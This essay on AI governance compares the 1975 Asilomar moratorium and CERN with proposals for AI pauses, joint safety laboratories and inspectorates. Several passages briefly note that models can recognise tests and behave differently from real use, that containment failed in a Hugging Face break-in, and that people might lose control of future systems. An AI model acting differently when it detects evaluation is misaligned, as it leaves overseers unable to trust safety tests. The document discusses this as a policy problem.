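In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only conference on AI at the same site. It produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which thousands of people and organisations have signed. Blue and Hogan find many of the principles vague, and the 1975 recommendations were more specific. One AI principle is that advanced AI "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources". The biologists also called for "commensurate" precautions, but they specified which experiments needed gloves and which needed an air lock. Nobody made the AI principles a condition of funding.

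In March 2023 the institute published an open letter that cited the principles and called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. The principles were by then six years old, whereas the biologists had paused first and written their rules during the pause. Berg and his co-signers had also promised to put off experiments in their own field, and several of them worked with the new methods. The pause proposed in 2023 depended on companies, which carried on training.

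The comparison has come back in 2026. *We need the Asilomar Conference for AI*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft, likens AI to recombinant DNA as something too dangerous to let loose. Luis Campos, the historian who wrote *Invoking Asilomar* (2025) for *Science* and co-organised the anniversary summit, is more measured. He said in Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* that technologies change, but the ways people weigh their prospects and risks "are often familiar". That is a good reason to study the 1975 conference, but the same remedy might not work for AI.

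The largest recent appeal from inside the industry differed from Berg's. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

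None of them promised to stop or delay anything. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, came closest to the spirit of 1974 in wanting laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

*Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) reports that Amodei published an open letter in September calling for government regulation, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed him. By October President Trump was instead calling on the industry to police itself (KQED, *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, 2026). That month the White House and leading companies released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) describes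 as a path towards a self-regulation standard.

### Why a promise to pause can fail

An invented example shows why companies might ask for a rule they will not impose on themselves. Two laboratories, A and B, have each promised to pause a risky line of research, and each must now decide whether to keep its promise. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for each laboratory, with A's result first.

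| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B, so both continue and get 1 each instead of the 3 each would get if both paused. This can happen even if neither is reckless or dishonest and each sincerely prefers that both pause.

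Now suppose that both depend on a funder that will withdraw a grant worth 2 from any laboratory that continues:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each laboratory now does better by pausing, scoring 3 instead of 2 if the other pauses and 0 instead of −1 if it does not. Breaking the promise previously gained a laboratory 1 point, so the threat of losing any grant worth more than 1 point would be enough if the funder always detected cheating. If the funder detects cheating with probability *p*, the expected loss is 2*p*, and the pause holds only if *p* is above one half.

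The arrangement fails if B is a private company with no grant to lose. A still pauses to keep its funding. B gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing, so it continues, and A gets 0. A funder that has leverage over only some of the laboratories may give the others the lead.

The example fits the NIH guidelines better than the moratorium, which held without any formal penalty. Biologists who cheated in 1974 still risked other losses, such as the respect of colleagues in a small field or their freedom from legislation. In the example, a loss of reputation worth more than 1 point would deter cheating as well as a lost grant. The biologists also had less to gain, because a few months' lead on two types of experiment was worth little compared with a career.

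### Whether AI has the same features

AI companies have much more to gain by continuing. At METR's rate of one doubling in time horizons every 3.6 months, a company that paused alone for seven months, as long as the biologists did, would miss 7 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 1.9 doublings. If its rivals kept to the trend, their time horizons would end up almost four times as long as its own. That gap matters more because money is at stake. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that commercial pressure and fiercer competition would make a voluntary consensus like Asilomar's harder to reach today.

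Frontier companies also have no equivalent of NIH. The UK AI Security Institute could attach safety conditions to its alignment grants, but these would not affect a company that pays for its own training. Compute is probably the closest equivalent to a grant, because a government could withhold it and even the richest developers need it.

A comment in Kumar's thread on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that molecular biology in 1975 was a small community, mostly in the United States, whereas AI research is huge and spread around the world. The relevant number, though, is how many organisations would have to agree, and it may be smaller for AI than it was for recombinant DNA. Very few companies have the compute to train a frontier model, while in 1974 the new methods were so easy that almost any laboratory in the field could have made a risky organism.

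The reply works best for a short pause. Open-weight models are probably no more than a year behind, so a year-long halt could let many more developers catch up with the companies that had stopped. The biologists also knew roughly when their pause might end, because they had asked for a meeting early the next year and expected it to let them resume. The commenter thinks an AI pause would ideally last much longer and have no fixed end date. The reward for breaking it would grow with every extra month.

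AI also has no counterpart to the weakened bacteria. The 1975 rule was useful because biologists could roughly sort experiments by risk and had suitable barriers for each level. AI developers can grade precautions too, but their risk estimates depend on tests that models can sometimes distinguish from real use, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that their containment can fail. Until the tests and containment improve, companies that agreed to match containment to risk would still argue about how risky a model is and how much containment it needs.

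Secrecy is the hardest problem, and Asilomar did not solve it for biology. Before the conference met, the Soviet Union had launched FERMENT, a secret programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA. Neither scientists' promises nor a treaty between states stopped it. The Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union had signed it but continued the programme. In the two-laboratory example, this is the case where *p* is close to zero, so even a very large penalty deters nobody. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which are harder to hide than a flask of bacteria, but outsiders who can see a building still cannot tell what a company is training inside it.

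## CERN: a joint public laboratory

Twelve European states founded CERN by treaty in 1954 to do physics that none of them could afford alone. According to a CERN brochure, the organization now has 24 member states and an annual budget of about 1.3 billion Swiss francs. CERN is the only one of the three precedents in which governments own the laboratory, so they do not have to rely on researchers' promises or on threats to withdraw grants.

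### Who controls what

The member states govern CERN through a Council, which approves the research programme, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General. Each state sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its national scientific interests, but has a single vote. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, most decisions need only a simple majority, although the Council tries to get close to unanimity.

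Physicists propose experiments, and a Scientific Policy Committee judges the merit of each proposal and makes recommendations to the Council. The committee's members are scientists whom their colleagues elect and the Council appoints for their eminence, regardless of nationality. Officials from national administrations sit on a separate Finance Committee. The two committees therefore consider merit and money separately before the Council decides on both.

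Most of the people who do research at CERN belong to other institutions. CERN (2017) counted about 13,000 of these associated scientists, engineers and technicians, compared with about 3,200 staff and fellows of its own.

The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* bars CERN from work for military requirements and requires it to make its results generally available. The founders gave up little by accepting these rules, because discoveries like the Higgs boson can't be sold or used in weapons.

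### From medicine to AI safety

The idea of a "CERN for AI" goes back to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur. He first suggested it publicly at the 2017 AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, according to GCSP, a security-policy centre in the city. Kevin Kohler's overview, *CERN for AI*, opens with Marcus's remark that he looked "with envy" at physicists and their huge international collaboration.

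Marcus was thinking of medicine at the time. He recalled in October 2023 that he had argued some problems in AI might be too complex for individual laboratories and not profitable enough to interest companies like Google and Facebook. In April 2023 he and the AI researcher Anka Reuel called for an International Agency for AI, a "global, neutral, non-profit" body through which governments, companies, non-profits and academics would look for technical and governance solutions. The agency would have a wider job than CERN, which does not govern anyone else's work.

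By October he was applying the original argument to safety. Every large company was making some effort, he wrote, but together they had not achieved much. Nobody could guarantee that a language model would stick to facts or resist users who tried to get round its rules. He wanted research on how criminals could use existing systems as well as on how people might lose control of future ones.

His point about size is much weaker now that the largest AI companies outspend any public research body, though it made sense when the alternative was a university laboratory. His point about profit is stronger. Companies have a reason to work on accuracy, because customers will pay for accurate answers, but they have less reason to build tools that expose their own faults. Chatham House lists benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for detecting bias among the goods that companies might undersupply.

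The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, estimates in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* that the AI industry spends about 2% of its research budget on safety, against 50–90% in other industries. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as safety research, but a gap that wide would remain under many definitions.

Marcus was still involved in 2025, when GCSP listed him as a speaker at a debate on the idea. By then, people were using the label for much more than safety.

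### One label, several institutions

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that have used the name. They fall roughly into four kinds:

- **A safety laboratory** would study and test models that companies build.
- **A public developer** would build its own models, usually in Europe. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, from a network of European AI researchers, has promoted publicly owned infrastructure and research since 2018.
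- **A shared computing facility** would give researchers compute. Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network has drawn on the analogy.
- **A merged frontier project** would replace competing efforts with one. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, favours this kind. He compares AI development today to a world where one person has to put up each building without enough time or expertise.

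These proposals would affect competition very differently. A safety laboratory leaves the number of developers unchanged, a public developer adds one, and a merger removes several. As early as October 2023, Wright, in a project for a course on AI governance, warned that it was unclear whether such proposals were meant to promote safety or capabilities. He also thought the comparison with CERN might give people a false sense that they knew how to build the institution.

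Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sounds closest to supporting the merger. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause on bigger models if every other company agreed. He replied, "I think so," and added that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating "in a scientific way" as they neared artificial general intelligence (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026).

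### The AI Safety Project

The most relevant design for AI safety science is the AI Safety Project of Ho and colleagues. It would have its own engineers, a lot of compute, and access to advanced models through agreements with AI companies. Its researchers would work on making systems reliable and harder to misuse. The reasoning is that safety research is a public good, so each company and country is tempted to let others pay for findings that everyone can use. A well-equipped joint laboratory might also attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else.

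Ho and colleagues thought that governments and companies already worried about the risks would probably start the laboratory, and they named the United States and the United Kingdom. Other countries would join later. The laboratory would publish its safety findings, but members could share ownership of its other inventions or license them cheaply, which would give countries a reason to join.

The United States looks unlikely to lead a joint laboratory now that its administration wants the AI industry to regulate itself. Britain's AI Security Institute already does part of the work such a laboratory would do, but the British government alone runs it.

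How much access to AI models the project would need depends on the research. Ho and colleagues point out that scientists can develop many safety tests by sending a model questions and reading its answers. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires access to the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. But it may not require the newest model, so a joint laboratory could begin with open-weight ones.

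### The Centre for Future Generations plan

*CERN for AI*, a more expensive plan published in 2024 by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (then the International Center for Future Generations), set a budget of €30–35 billion over three years to secure competitive compute. By the think tank's own comparison, that equals a third of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research fund.

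In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) set out how such a laboratory could be organised. Despite the name, they took the research structure from ARPA, the US agency (now DARPA) that created the forerunner of the internet. Agencies of this type avoid hiring permanent researchers and let programme directors assemble outside teams for ambitious projects. Petropoulos and colleagues would accept a success rate of about one programme in ten if the successes were big enough. They would add in-house teams for work that needs tight security or a fast exchange of ideas.

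Member countries would keep ultimate control of the laboratory. Membership would start with the EU and its close neighbours, plus partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Two boards of experts would monitor whether the work served the mission and how the laboratory scaled and deployed its models. Companies would help pay for the laboratory, which would be set up as a Joint Undertaking, a type of partnership under EU law.

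Each of these choices has a practical reason, but together they leave little of CERN beyond the pooled money and government control. CERN has its own treaty, takes only public funding and publishes its results. Its success becomes weaker evidence that the plan would work as the plan moves further from that model.

The plan's commitment to safety is also only partial. At least 25% of spending on compute and staff would go to "foundational" programmes, such as interpretability and systems with mathematically guaranteed limits. The rest could go to larger models, applications and hardware. Even so, a quarter of €30–35 billion is €7.5–8.8 billion, or at least €2.5 billion a year. The British institute's Alignment Project has £27 million in total, roughly one-eightieth of that annual sum.

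Spread evenly, the whole plan would cost €10–11.7 billion a year. For comparison, Petropoulos and colleagues cite Microsoft's planned infrastructure spending for 2025. The euro conversions are approximate.

| | Yearly spending | Multiple of CERN's budget |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | 1.3 billion Swiss francs (€1.4 billion) | 1 |
| Centre for Future Generations plan | €10–11.7 billion | 7–8 |
| Microsoft, infrastructure, 2025 | $80 billion (€70 billion) | 50 |

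Microsoft's data centres also serve paying customers, so not all of that money funds work that competes with a research laboratory. But no company wants to build a collider, so CERN has never faced a rival with anything like 50 times its budget.

Petropoulos and colleagues answered that the richest developer does not always win, and cited the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with fewer resources. The think tank itself later weakened this example in its submission on AI in science, where it noted that DeepSeek's efficiency gains still required billions of dollars' worth of infrastructure, comparable to that of Western laboratories.

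### What the EU has funded

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a summit in Paris that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". Hoos and Irgens argue in *The European Commission is playing with words* that she has not delivered one. They lead Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories that wants a real one. They attribute CERN's success to a treaty, independence from industry, the two kinds of delegate, stable long-term money, a single site, and scientists who return home with what they have learned.

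The Commission's main project under the label is the AI gigafactories, which are large computing centres. It opened bidding for seven of them on 30 July 2026 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The EU hopes for more than €10 billion from public funds, including matching money from member states, and another €20 billion from private investors (Telecompaper, *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*). Only about €1 billion is committed so far, and the chips will be American (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, 2026).

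The gigafactories fail at least two of Cairne's criteria, because they are on several sites and would get most of their money from private investors. They also provide computing power but have no research agenda of their own. The Centre for Future Generations wants to fill that gap with the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a research body that the Commission announced in 2025. RAISE would become the main user of the public share of the gigafactories' compute.

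A joint laboratory may be closer to being built. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, European countries have agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab to work on frontier models. The lab is due to start in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial public and private funding. The French presidency announced it on 2 December 2026 in *L'Europe lance EFAI*, as a way to advance European research in "sovereign" AI. The initial funding is about a tenth of what the Centre for Future Generations thinks a competitive laboratory needs each year.

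The aim is to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers, a reasonable goal but different from Marcus's in 2023. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, made a similar complaint about the EU's plans early on. *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (Research Professional News, 2025) reports him saying that CERN was about international collaboration to advance fundamental science, and that an AI version should not become a race to train ever-bigger models "in the name of 'sovereignty'".

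### Borrowed models and borrowed staff

CERN owns the machines its users need, whereas a safety laboratory would have to borrow the models it studied. Chatham House expects the laboratory to need the models' training data and details of their design as well. Companies have volunteered to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House questions how much this will mean unless the law requires it.

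Its more hopeful suggestion is that a joint laboratory could arrange access to rival companies' models and compare them, which no single company could do. A company might well prefer giving access to one secure laboratory rather than to twenty national ones, but it could still refuse unless the member states were willing to require access by law.

Some research can be done without access to proprietary models. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (March 2026) proposed a centre for such work, with about 14 scholars and $12 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the Centre for Future Generations' yearly figure. It would study competition between developers and whether companies' safety frameworks constrain them. The centre would be good value, but its research would not by itself make any model safer. Some of its planned work, such as analysis after an incident, would also depend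 on what companies disclosed.

Ho and colleagues would let people hold posts at both a public laboratory and a company, so that the laboratory does not take safety researchers away from companies. Most CERN researchers keep their jobs at home, which shows that this can work on a large scale, but their employers are mostly universities and institutes that want the results published. A researcher who split the week between OpenAI and a public laboratory would carry trade secrets between the two, and OpenAI has already dismissed three people in a dispute over what they shared.

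The companies might also come to dominate the laboratory. Chatham House thinks CERN's Council offers some protection, because many countries have a say and none has more than one vote. That stops a powerful member from taking over, but it does much less to stop a supplier that every member depends on. Purely public funding, as at CERN, would remove only one source of the companies' influence.

### Rivals and values

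CERN came out of unusual circumstances just after the Second World War, when Europe was in ruins, its scientists were leaving for America, and the physicist Niels Bohr and others were lobbying governments for a joint laboratory. Chatham House considers it harder to start an international body now than it was then. Most leading AI companies are in the United States and China.

According to Hoos and Irgens, 12 countries pooled their resources in CERN because none could match the United States or the Soviet Union alone, not because they wanted to reconcile the two. CERN is therefore a good precedent for middle-sized countries that want to keep up, but a poor one for a laboratory shared by the United States and China. Ho and colleagues would restrict membership of an AI laboratory at first for security reasons, which is politically easier but leaves out at least one of the main rivals.

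CERN's ban on military work would also be hard to copy. Research on whether a model can break into computers is safety research, but it is equally useful to an army. Publishing everything could help attackers, while keeping secrets would require the laboratory's members to trust one another far more than CERN's do.

Chatham House also points out that AI safety, unlike particle physics, involves values and effects on society as well as technical performance. A laboratory can measure how often a model gives dangerous advice, but not how much of that risk people should accept in return for a useful product. Some harms also appear only after a model is released. As one remedy, Chatham House mentions letting a representative sample of the public help decide what the research should cover. CERN's Council has no equivalent, because its delegates represent governments and scientists.

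### Research or inspection first

Some campaigners think a CERN for AI would be a distraction. They argue that safety is held back by a lack of enforcement and political will, so more research would not help much. They expect that a new public developer would be generations behind the companies, and they think a pause followed by a merger of the leading developers would help but is unrealistic. They want governments to agree on "red lines" that no developer may cross, and then to create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections.

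The 2026 Singapore Consensus acknowledges that better research is not enough. The nuclear precedent is more complicated than campaigners suggest, because the institution came before the main agreement. The IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier criticises the US Senate's 2024 roadmap for AI policy for emphasising regulation to support innovation over investment in research on AI's risks.

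Whether research must come before inspection depends on the rule. Inspectors could check a limit on compute fairly soon, because large data centres are relatively easy to find. A rule that no model may deceive its users would be harder to check. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but AI inspectors would have to rely on tests that some models recognise as tests. Until research produces better tests, inspectors could not tell whether a developer had complied.

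Governments could also build both institutions together. In a design published by the Future of Life Institute (2024), only countries that signed a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could accumulate large amounts of compute, and chip import restrictions would enforce the rule. Frontier training would move to a single joint facility, which would share its models under the inspectorate's supervision. The plan would depend on the countries that control the supply of chips, above all the United States.
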